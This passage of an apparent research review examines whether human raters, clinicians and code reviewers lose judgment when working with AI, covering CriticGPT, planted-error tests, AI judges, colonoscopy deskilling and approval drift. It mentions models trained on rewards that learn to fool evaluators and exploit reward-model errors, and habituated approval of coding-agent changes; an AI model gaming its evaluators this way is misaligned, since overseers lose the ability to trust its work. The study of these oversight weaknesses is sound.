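CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did when they reviewed the code without AI help. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of comparisons, though this also measures approval. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. This is direct evidence that false approvals had entered a commercial system's training data, but it doesn't show how common they were.

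The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, especially in long critiques. McAleese and colleagues warned that these false reports could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors who started from a critic's draft often deleted some of its comments. These teams of contractor and critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reviewers with CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The company said it was starting to build similar critics into its rating process.

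### Experts faced with a judge's planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI judge is wrong. The EduPanel system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned participants that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores rather than copy them, but did not mention the planted errors.

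| | AI score deliberately made wrong | AI score about right |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings | 312 | 960 |
| Expert disagreed with the AI | 44% | 10% |
| Expert revised her own score | 21% | 17% |
| Expert revised her score in the AI's direction, as a share of all ratings | about 4% | 16% |

The experts caught 44 percent of the bad verdicts and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the good ones, which gives a d-prime of about 1.1. They could tell good verdicts from bad ones, but let more than half of the bad ones pass. They caught large errors more often, flagging 55 percent of the scores that were four points off and 29 percent of those that were two points off.

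The paper also reports a "misdirection rate" of 17 percent, measured as a share of the revisions experts made after seeing a planted error. They revised about 66 of the 312 scores, and about 11 of those revisions moved towards the false score and away from the correct one. Planted errors therefore misled the experts in less than 4 percent of the 312 cases.

That result is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the experts resisted bad advice because they recognised it. They often recognised an error and kept their own score, which was sensible if that score was already right. But they left 83 percent of their scores unchanged even when the AI was right, so some may have been reluctant to revise anything. They had also committed to a score before they saw the AI's, whereas a rater who asks a chatbot first has no earlier judgment of her own to return to.

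### When help improves judgment and when it only increases agreement

The experts agreed with each other more after seeing EduPanel's unaltered scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that the system helps experts make more consistent judgments. The typical spread of the experts' scores fell from 0.98 to 0.85 points, which is what would happen if each expert moved 13 percent of the way towards the AI's score. That movement would shrink the spread by the same amount even if the AI's score were wrong, so the increase in consistency doesn't show that the experts became more accurate.

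The experts' average error also fell, from 0.87 points to 0.73, but the researcher who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against the experts' own unaided consensus. No group scored the videos a second time without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

In one of the videos, the narrator placed DNA replication in Prophase I, a stage of cell division, when it happens earlier. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one reported not knowing enough biology to judge it. EduPanel pointed out the error. This could help the experts tell a right answer from a wrong one, because it gave them a specific claim they could look up.

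This kind of help also depends on the AI making different mistakes from the rater. Suppose a rater and an AI checker each catch 60 percent of wrong answers and wrongly reject 10 percent of right ones. If their mistakes are independent and she rejects every answer that either of them flags, she catches 84 percent of the wrong answers and rejects 19 percent of the right ones. Her d-prime rises from about 1.5 to 1.9. If the checker flags exactly the same answers as she does, her d-prime stays at 1.5, even if she feels more confident. An assistant trained on the approval of similar raters may be closer to this second case, where the checker repeats her mistakes.

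In experiments on AI-assisted rating, seeing the AI's conclusion often made raters' judgments worse. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied examples on which an AI model had low confidence. People working alone judged 69.3 percent of them correctly, compared with 60 percent for the model. When raters saw the model's judgment with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on the examples the model got wrong. Showing raters two of the model's outputs with opposite judgments seemed to reduce the problem, perhaps because they then had to compare the reasons.

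*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also used questions on which the model was unsure. Showing people the model's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions it got right and did not significantly change their accuracy on those it got wrong. They adopted 77 percent of its correct suggestions and 61 percent of its wrong ones. If adopting a suggestion counts as approving it, their d-prime for telling correct suggestions from wrong ones was only about 0.5. People who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9 percent of the time, so rejecting more of the wrong suggestions would not by itself have corrected many answers.

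Raters can also be misled while spending more time on a question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which three unaided raters all chose the correct option, A, in 27 to 80 seconds. Three others had help from an AI that broke the question into smaller ones and answered them. One of these asked which option was better overall, and the AI answered B. All three raters chose B, after 57 to 347 seconds. The researchers chose this example from the cases with the largest effects, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. In another case, raters seemed to trust the AI's "suspicious" verdict too much, but the researchers then read the transcript and found the data theft the AI had described, so the official label was probably wrong rather than the raters.

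Following an AI can also be the right choice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested reviewers of court cases in which the defendant had not responded. The AI did better than unaided people on every requirement they had to check. Assisted reviewers caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. Better verdicts would improve the training data even if the reviewers were partly deferring to the AI. But the improvement would last only as long as the AI remained more reliable than the reviewers on the cases they judged, and it wouldn't mean that they had become better at judging alone.

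### Whether people still supply the reward

If developers stop training on human verdicts, a decline in human judgment cannot directly affect the next system. Developers can already replace some of those verdicts with automatic checks, such as running a program on a set of tests, or with an AI judge that compares answers or scores them against written instructions.

Developers still used human ratings in September 2026. Cox reports that some projects for OpenAI can involve more than ten thousand contractors. In Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly to make them less sycophantic. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic also uses human reviewers to improve its models, with conversations from users who have opted in. The objection is right about the available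 methods, but it is unproven as a description of how companies train their models, because neither report gives the share of training that depends on human ratings. Project Lily also shows that developers can use these ratings to work against flattery, if the raters recognise it.

Automatic checks break the loop most cleanly when they measure what matters. A math answer that matches the known solution is rewarded however tired or deskilled the raters are. Many checks are less complete. Wen and colleagues' two-test reward was also automatic, but training on it produced programs that fooled evaluators more often. Pang and colleagues found that even when a check is sound, the remaining errors can be hard to see.

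Automatic checks also don't cover some kinds of work. If they supplied the reward for 80 percent of training tasks, people might still supply all of it for advice, explanations and personal writing. The loop could remain at full strength on those tasks even if it looked nearly gone in an average across all tasks.

An AI judge that developers never update can't lose skill, but training a model against it still favours whatever errors the judge misses. The judge may have learned to miss some of these errors from human raters, and comparing it with labels from the same raters would not expose them. Wu's "clean" judge had the same limitation.

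AI judges can also be biased. The version of EduPanel built on Google's Gemini scored the visual qualities of videos 0.67 points too high on average, while a version built on an OpenAI GPT model showed almost no average bias on them. Both scored factual accuracy too high, by 0.83 and 0.66 points respectively. These figures are rough because they come from only 12 videos, and they don't show why the scores were too high, but they suggest that a second judge from another company can correct some of the first judge's errors and share others.

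### When systems and judges drift together

An AI judge can also become less useful because developers build it into the systems it is supposed to assess. Dietz calls this the "co-adaptation spiral" in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*. Her argument concerns search systems, including those that use a language model to write an answer from the retrieved documents. Researchers first compare an AI judge's scores with human assessments of existing systems. If the two agree, the judge looks like a cheap replacement for people.

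Developers then put the same kind of judge inside their systems, for example to rank documents or filter training data. Dietz stresses that this can bring real improvements, which human assessors have confirmed. But these systems then produce output that the judge rates highly. When researchers use a similar judge to compare them, the scores partly measure how well each system has matched the judge, so a system could move up the rankings without becoming more useful to people.

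Suppose a search system makes 100 errors and a judge catches 80 of them. If developers use the judge as a filter, and the system doesn't replace the rejected answers with new errors, 20 remain. If the same judge then evaluates the filtered system and gives the same verdicts, it finds none of those 20 errors. Repeating the original validation test wouldn't reveal them either, because the judge still catches 80 percent of the errors in the original outputs. To find the remaining errors, someone has to assess the new system's outputs independently.

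Shared software makes the problem worse, but Dietz argues that the problem could occur without it. As systems improve, they may all satisfy everything a judge can check. The judge then can't distinguish the best systems from the merely good ones, even if people can. The judge discriminates less well because the outputs have changed, as Wen and colleagues found with human evaluators. Dietz proposes testing for this by measuring how well a judge separates increasingly good systems. Her paper reports no new experiment, so it doesn't establish how far the spiral has gone in search or whether it is as strong in chatbot training.

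Using several judges or varying their instructions may not help for long, because developers can build those measures into their systems too. Dietz instead wants people to assess current systems in every round of development, using material that a language model can't easily guess, such as lists of facts a good answer should contain. She argues that developers can't build human judgment into a system and reuse it as they can an AI judge. But they can approximate it with a reward model, and RLHF trains systems to exploit what that model gets wrong as well as what it gets right.

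Fresh human judgments also provide an independent check on an AI judge only if people make them themselves. If a contractor secretly copies a chatbot's verdict, researchers may end up testing the judge against its own opinion. OpenAI's contractors work under rules meant to prevent this. But a complete ban on AI help would leave reviewers to find bugs alone, and McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers from the pool used to train ChatGPT missed many bugs that an AI critic could catch.

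## Field records of specialists and code reviewers

A ban on AI help works only if raters who use AI elsewhere in their work can still judge well without it. Hour-long experiments can't test this, but clinics and software projects keep records of people's work over months. Researchers have used these records to follow the same people as they gained experience with AI.

### Colonoscopies without AI

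During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

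Four Polish centres introduced the system in November and December 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the examination date determined whether doctors used the AI, so they couldn't save it for difficult patients. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the system. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

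The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

| | Before AI arrived | After, without AI | After, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but its size is very uncertain.

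The detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor. If 40 percent of patients had an adenoma in both periods, doctors found adenomas in 71 percent of those patients in the first period and 56 percent in the second. But nobody re-examined the patients for missed adenomas, so the real percentages are unknown. If the share of patients with an adenoma had been about a fifth lower in the second period, the detection rate would have fallen by the same amount even if the doctors' skill hadn't changed.

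Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, in the second period as in the first (0.063 and 0.062 per colonoscopy). This might mean they missed only less dangerous growths, but the numbers are too small to be sure. The data are compatible with a rise or fall of nearly half.

### What else changed that winter

In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of AI. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59 in the second period, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But more of the patients in that period were men, who have more adenomas than women. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI arrived, almost the same as without the adjustment. However, they adjusted only for whether a patient was under 60, not for exact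 age, and they didn't know why 37 percent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

The number of diagnostic colonoscopies also rose, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier doctors might have had less time or been more tired. Records of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel could have tested this, but the data include none.

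Osmani's figures may overstate the increase in workload, because they cover only diagnostic examinations. If these examinations replaced screening appointments, the doctors may not have been much busier. But they would have seen more people from the waiting list, who might have differed from earlier patients in ways the researchers didn't record.

Season could also explain the drop in detection, since the first period was mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter. The study included no centres without AI, so it is unclear whether detection also dropped where AI was not used.

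An earlier randomised trial found that the same device raised detection by about 20 percent in relative terms. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients with the device, compared with 28.4 percent without it in the autumn. That difference could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if something had lowered detection throughout the second period and the AI had made up part of the loss. A change in patients, a heavier workload or a general decline in the doctors' attention could all produce this pattern, so it doesn't identify the cause.

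The rate also fell unevenly, by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two centres with the highest starting rates but only about 4 points and 1 point at the others. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever happens in between. The five women doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for roughly two thirds of that shortfall. The average fall may therefore reflect a large change among a few doctors, or a few doctors who had done unusually well in the autumn.

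### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani questioned whether someone with decades of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might just have changed their habits. The doctors also kept practising without AI, which supports his view. They performed 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first.

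By contrast, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they had to work without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a clearer case of deskilling, because the software had done those tasks for them for years.

The way doctors look at the screen could change much faster. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was marking polyps for them. Doctors used to waiting for a marker might keep looking less actively when they work without AI. The participants who classified tissue samples in Vicente and Matute's study likewise kept making an AI's error after they stopped using it.

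In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and focus more on other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas is consistent with this, but the study didn't measure where doctors focused. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that such a shift becomes unsafe if doctors lose the abilities they need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

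In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Later evidence from Norway, Japan and the United States

Mori also worked on a follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which found no lasting loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

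| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. This estimate adjusts for differences between doctors but not for changes in the patients they saw. The interval excludes a lasting loss as large as the main Polish estimate, though the confidence intervals of the two results overlap.

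Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using AI. A temporary loss would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill, but the Norwegian result has other possible explanations. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and some found its sound alerts especially disturbing. If they never came to rely on it, they had little reason to get worse. The study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding tiny ones. Among the less experienced doctors, an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

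Doctors in Japan, like those in Poland, alternated between working with and without AI, but their unaided detection didn't decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, installed the AI in half the examination rooms at one centre and compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies over three years. Without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent improved, and those below that level showed no significant change. As in Norway, though, the doctors had time to gain experience, and that gain could have outweighed a loss from using AI.

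*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the Japanese study, calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term AI use does not deskill endoscopists. The editorial acknowledges that the research team included developers of the AI. It wrongly says that detection in the Polish study fell especially among less experienced doctors, since all the doctors in that study were highly experienced.

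The Japanese data also led to a dispute about whether the detection rate is a good measure of a doctor's work. A doctor can raise it by finding more tiny growths that might never have caused harm. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that AI may encourage this at the expense of more important findings, and that the rate could then be open to gaming. They note that examinations without AI found significantly more high-grade adenomas and cancers.

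*Reply to Henry and East*, by the Japanese team, gives counts that make the difference look smaller. Doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each. The disputed percentages, 4.6 and 3.0, fit these counts as shares of all adenomas found, not as shares of patients. If the team calculated them that way, the AI group's percentage was lower mainly because those doctors found many more small adenomas. The difference in cancers was larger, at 31 without AI and 16 with it. The team argues that the cancers, which averaged 20.6 millimetres across, were so large that AI would hardly have affected whether doctors found them, so the groups probably differed in some other way.

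A much larger American study had the comparison group that the Polish one lacked. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, researchers randomly chose 42 Veterans Affairs facilities to receive AI and compared them with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others. This is good evidence that making AI available raises detection, but the study didn't test how doctors who had used AI performed without it. Its first author, Jason Dominitz, treats deskilling as an open question. Adding some days without AI at the facilities that have it could help answer that question.

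In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right for colonoscopy. The Polish result is a reason to test doctors' skill without AI, but the later studies make a large and permanent loss less likely.

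None of this tests the effects of training for approval. Developers train a polyp detector to mark growths, not to please the endoscopist. If doctors do get worse after using one, the cause may be disuse of their own skills or reliance on its markers, but it can't be errors that training selected because doctors missed them. If the Polish researchers are right about the cause, a system can weaken its user's judgment without gaming anyone's approval. Whether gaming approval would weaken that judgment further remains untested.

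### Approvals of AI-written code

Code reviewers are closer to the evaluators in the proposed loop, because they judge the AI's own work. AI coding agents now submit changes to shared software projects as pull requests, which a person can review before the project adopts them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of these requests on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They followed 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten requests, through 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The agents included GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

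When the researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Of the reviewers, 52 percent became more approving, 28 percent less approving, and the rest didn't change. The researchers also divided each reviewer's history into tenths, from the first reviews to the latest.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
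| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without either verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

More than half of the reviews were comments without a verdict, so the low approval rates don't mean that reviewers rejected most of the code. The share of comment-only reviews, calculated as the remainder after the two verdicts, fell by about 9 points, so most of the rise in approvals came from people giving a verdict where they might earlier have only commented. Among reviews with a verdict, approvals rose from 71 to 88 percent.

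The median time between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time spent waiting, so a reviewer who opened a request after 13 hours and approved it in a minute would count as slow.

### Earned trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that the agents deserved more trust. They may have faced a growing backlog and approved more requests to get through it. Or, after many uneventful reviews, they may have begun approving requests out of habit, with less inspection.

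The researchers favour habituation combined with a growing workload as the explanation, mainly because comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most (correlation −0.56). The researchers think people who had only gained trust would have approved more often but kept inspecting as closely.

That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the number of comments also depends on how many problems reviewers find to point out. If the agents made fewer mistakes, reviewers who read every line as carefully as before would approve more changes and comment less, so better code could produce the same correlation as careless reviewing. Even if reviewers did inspect less, that may have been sensible for an agent with a good record. Data on how long they had the code open, or whether they ran it, would be better evidence of how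 closely they looked.

The evidence for a growing workload is also indirect. Longer waits suggest a backlog, but they could reflect when agents submitted their work. The researchers found no clear relationship between how long a request waited and whether the reviewer approved it.

They made several checks to rule out other causes:

- **General leniency.** The researchers collected 11,415 reviews of code written by people in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8 percent of this code and 30.7 percent of the agents' code. By June, approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1 percent, about 10 points below that of the agents' code. Reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone.
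- **Easier requests.** The typical size of the agents' changes stayed about the same over the period. That counts against the idea that agents had switched to trivial work, but a change of the same size can be simpler or better written.
- **Improvement in one agent.** Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approvals rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin. This fits a change in the reviewers, but all the main agents received updates during 2025, so they may all have improved. Cursor's approvals fell by 10.3 points, in a sample of only ten reviewers.
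- **The passage of time.** For each of 343 reviewers, the researchers estimated separate effects of experience and of the date. Approval rose with experience, with an average coefficient of 0.11, while the coefficient for the date was −0.007.

The comparison with human-written code is the most useful of these checks, but it leaves another explanation possible. Programmers may have begun to give agents routine jobs and keep the difficult ones for themselves. Approval of agents' code would then rise and approval of human-written code would fall, even if reviewers judged both as before. The comparison also covers reviewers as a group, because only 26 of them had reviewed enough of agents' code in both periods to compare individually.

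The check on time is less convincing. Yu and colleagues conclude that the date contributed little, but its coefficient seems to be the effect of a single day, while the coefficient for experience is the effect of a single review. A fall of 0.007 a day in the log-odds of approval adds up to 0.7 over 100 days, enough to halve the odds. Experience and the date also increase together, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate.

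### The missing defect rate

The most serious gap, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, so the rise in approvals could reflect either better code or worse reviewing.

Suppose reviewers approve half of the sound changes and 10 percent of the faulty ones. If half of an agent's changes are sound, reviewers approve 30 percent of its work, and 5 of every 100 changes are faulty but approved. If the agent improves until two thirds of its changes are sound, approval rises to about 37 percent even though the reviewers haven't changed, and false approvals fall to about 3 in 100. If the agent stays the same but reviewers become more lenient, approving 55 percent of sound changes and 19 percent of faulty ones, approval also rises to 37 percent, but false approvals rise to between 9 and 10 in 100.

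These invented figures show why researchers can't tell from a higher approval rate whether evaluators are making more mistakes. To find out, they could count how many approved changes someone later removed or had to repair. They would also need to check some changes that reviewers didn't approve, because fewer defects could mean either better code or stricter reviewing.

The same problem affects records of permission requests, in which a coding agent asks a user to allow a step such as running a command or deleting a file. A user who approves almost everything may have stopped reading the requests because of approval fatigue, or the agent may rarely propose anything harmful. A log that contains only the approvals doesn't show which explanation is right. Planting a few harmful requests under safe conditions would show how many the user catches, and repeating the test months later would show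 whether the user catches fewer.

### What each record lacks

The colonoscopy and code-review studies have almost opposite gaps. In the colonoscopy study, researchers measured what doctors found in patients, but the AI wasn't trained for approval, and the key result came from days when doctors had no AI output to judge. In the code-review study, people repeatedly approved or criticised work by AI, which is much closer to the rating that trains a chatbot. But nobody checked whether their verdicts were right, and the study had no comparable agent trained without human approval.

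The fall in adenoma detection can't show that code reviewers were approving more bad code, because the two groups had different tasks. The endoscopists had to find growths without help, while the reviewers had to decide how far to trust a system that may have been improving. Neither study examined whether the verdicts affected the training of another system.

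## Public votes on chatbots that did not change

Developers kept updating the coding agents that GitHub reviewers judged, so the reviewers' rising approval could have come from better code. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) avoided this problem in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* by studying public votes on chatbots that did not change.

The data come from Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and then picks the better answer, calls it a tie or clicks "both are bad". The site picks the models and reveals their names only after the vote, so voters can't go by a model's reputation unless they recognise its style. A "both are bad" vote depends on the voter's threshold for a good enough answer, whereas picking the better answer requires only a comparison.

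Many of the models were frozen. Some were dated releases such as gpt-4-0314, which companies publish as fixed versions. Others had published weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Chen and colleagues excluded 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that might refer to a changing model. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. If verdicts on the same pair change, further training can't have made the errors harder to see. The cause must be the voters, the prompts they write or the way the site and the companies run the models.

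### Harsher verdicts and a steady ranking

Chen and colleagues compared each pair of models only with the same pair at different times. The changes in the table are in percentage points per month.

| Verdict | Average share | Change, whole period | Change, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer is better | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
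| Stronger model wins, as a share of votes for one answer | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Half of the votes were on pairs of chatbots that appeared together for about two months or less, so the researchers had to piece the long trend together from overlapping pairs. But 14 pairs drew 50 or more votes in each of two separate periods, one from May to October 2023 and the other from February to August 2024. Voters clicked "both are bad" more often in the later period for every one of these pairs, and the average share went from 15.5 to 23.3 percent.

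A change in who visits the site can't explain the whole rise. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared each voter's later votes with their earlier ones. It rose by 2.30 points a month when they compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair, although only 11,642 votes allowed that comparison. Voters' first recorded votes were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month. However, the site identifies voters by internet address, so it may count a whole office as one voter or one person as several.

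The models on the site improved greatly over the same period. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that went to "both are bad" moved from 19.4 to 20.6 percent. Chen and colleagues think people judge each answer against the AI they are used to, so better models raise the standard. Any such adjustment seems slow, because seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next.

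"Both are bad" votes rose, so these voters did not simply become more accepting as they read more AI answers. However, they chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots and may be more critical than most users. Unlike code reviewers, they also had no work waiting for their approval.

The last row of the table bears on whether voters became worse at telling good answers from bad ones. If they had, they should have chosen the stronger model less often, with its share moving towards 50 percent. In 2024 the share stayed flat, with a 95 percent interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the change over those seven and a half months, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. If choosing the stronger model counts as correct, a share of 66.5 percent corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.60, and a fall of 1.9 points would lower it to about 0.53. The data are therefore consistent with a loss of up to about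 an eighth in voters' ability to tell the models apart, but not with a large loss.

The record for 2023 is less reassuring. The stronger model's share fell during the first months, at its lowest to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December onwards it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. Voters becoming worse at telling stronger models from weaker ones could cause such a fall. But only about 105,000 of the votes, or 8 percent, date from 2023, and the early ones covered few models. The researchers also compared every month with May 2023, so if voters happened to favour the stronger models unusually often that month, every later month would look low.

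### Changes in prompts, servers and the web page

Voters could have become harsher because they were asking harder questions, and their prompts did change. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the share of prompts written in English fell from over 80 percent to nearly 50 percent between April 2023 and January 2025, while the share of maths, coding and longer conversations grew.

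Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, code, maths and seven labels a language model had given each prompt for difficulty and content. This lowered the rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts with no follow-up questions, the rise was 1.30 points. There was also a rise in each of the seven most common languages.

The labels may miss some kinds of difficulty. A regular visitor might learn which short trick questions defeat chatbots, and then click "both are bad" more often without having become stricter. The voting log contains no text, so the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical prompts. Among prompts that the log marked as recurring often, they found a rise of 1.61 points a month, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

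The researchers also calculated how much the unrecorded features of prompts would have to matter to account for the whole rise. On one standard set of assumptions, recorded and unrecorded features together would have to explain 23 percent of the variation in votes, while the recorded features alone explained 2 percent.

Companies can also change how a fixed model behaves, for example by altering its hidden instructions or the maximum length of its answers. Chen and colleagues tested 40 models for changes in answer length and classed only eight as stable. Answers from Llama 3 70B, whose weights are fixed, got 5.9 percent longer each month, while those from gpt-4-0125-preview got 4.0 percent shorter. The analysis adjusted for the opposing model, the length of the prompt and whether it was in English, but the kinds of questions people asked might still have changed.

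In pairs where both models had a stable answer length, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.16 points a month. That is a third less than the main figure, but the average share was also lower in these pairs, so the proportional rise was about the same.

Programmers also edited the voting page's code 56 times during the period. Chen and colleagues found a rise of 1.03 points a month when they looked only at trends between edits, and 2.61 points when they separated the periods only at the 11 largest edits. Traffic and "both are bad" votes jumped in the last week of the data, but the rise was still 1.56 points without that week. The direction of the change is well supported, but its size depends a good deal on the method.

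### Using frozen models as a reference

Verdicts on different frozen models became harsher together, so some pairs can show how much of the change on another pair is shared. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they used all the frozen pairs that did not include it to estimate how much harsher or milder voters were in each month. They then subtracted those monthly shifts from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.

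Before the correction, "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse. After it, the average rise was 0.19 points. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

A company could use the same method to check whether complaints about its product reflect a real decline. If "both are bad" votes rise by 5 points for the product and by 4 points for the reference pairs, only 1 point of the increase is specific to the product.

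The correction removes any shift the pairs have in common, including one caused by harder prompts or a change to the web page, so its success doesn't prove that the voters caused the shift. It would also hide a shared loss of judgment. If voters became worse at noticing invented citations from every model, the reference pairs would change too, and the correction would subtract that change. Detecting the loss would require answers with known errors. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws in future work to separate a higher threshold from closer scrutiny, because a "both are bad" vote can't distinguish them.

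The drift also matters for training, because a developer who combines accept-or-reject labels from 2023 and 2024 mixes two standards. The later voters were more likely to reject an answer of the same quality. Labels that record which of two answers a voter preferred avoid this problem.

### What a steady ranking can hide

Chen and colleagues measured a model's strength by its Bradley–Terry rating, which is calculated from voters' preferences. They got nearly the same result when they repeated the analysis with ratings from alternate weeks, so that no vote was assessed against a ranking it had helped to determine, but those ratings also came from votes. The log does not record which answers were correct, so no one can say how many of the extra rejected answers were wrong, or how many wrong answers voters still preferred.

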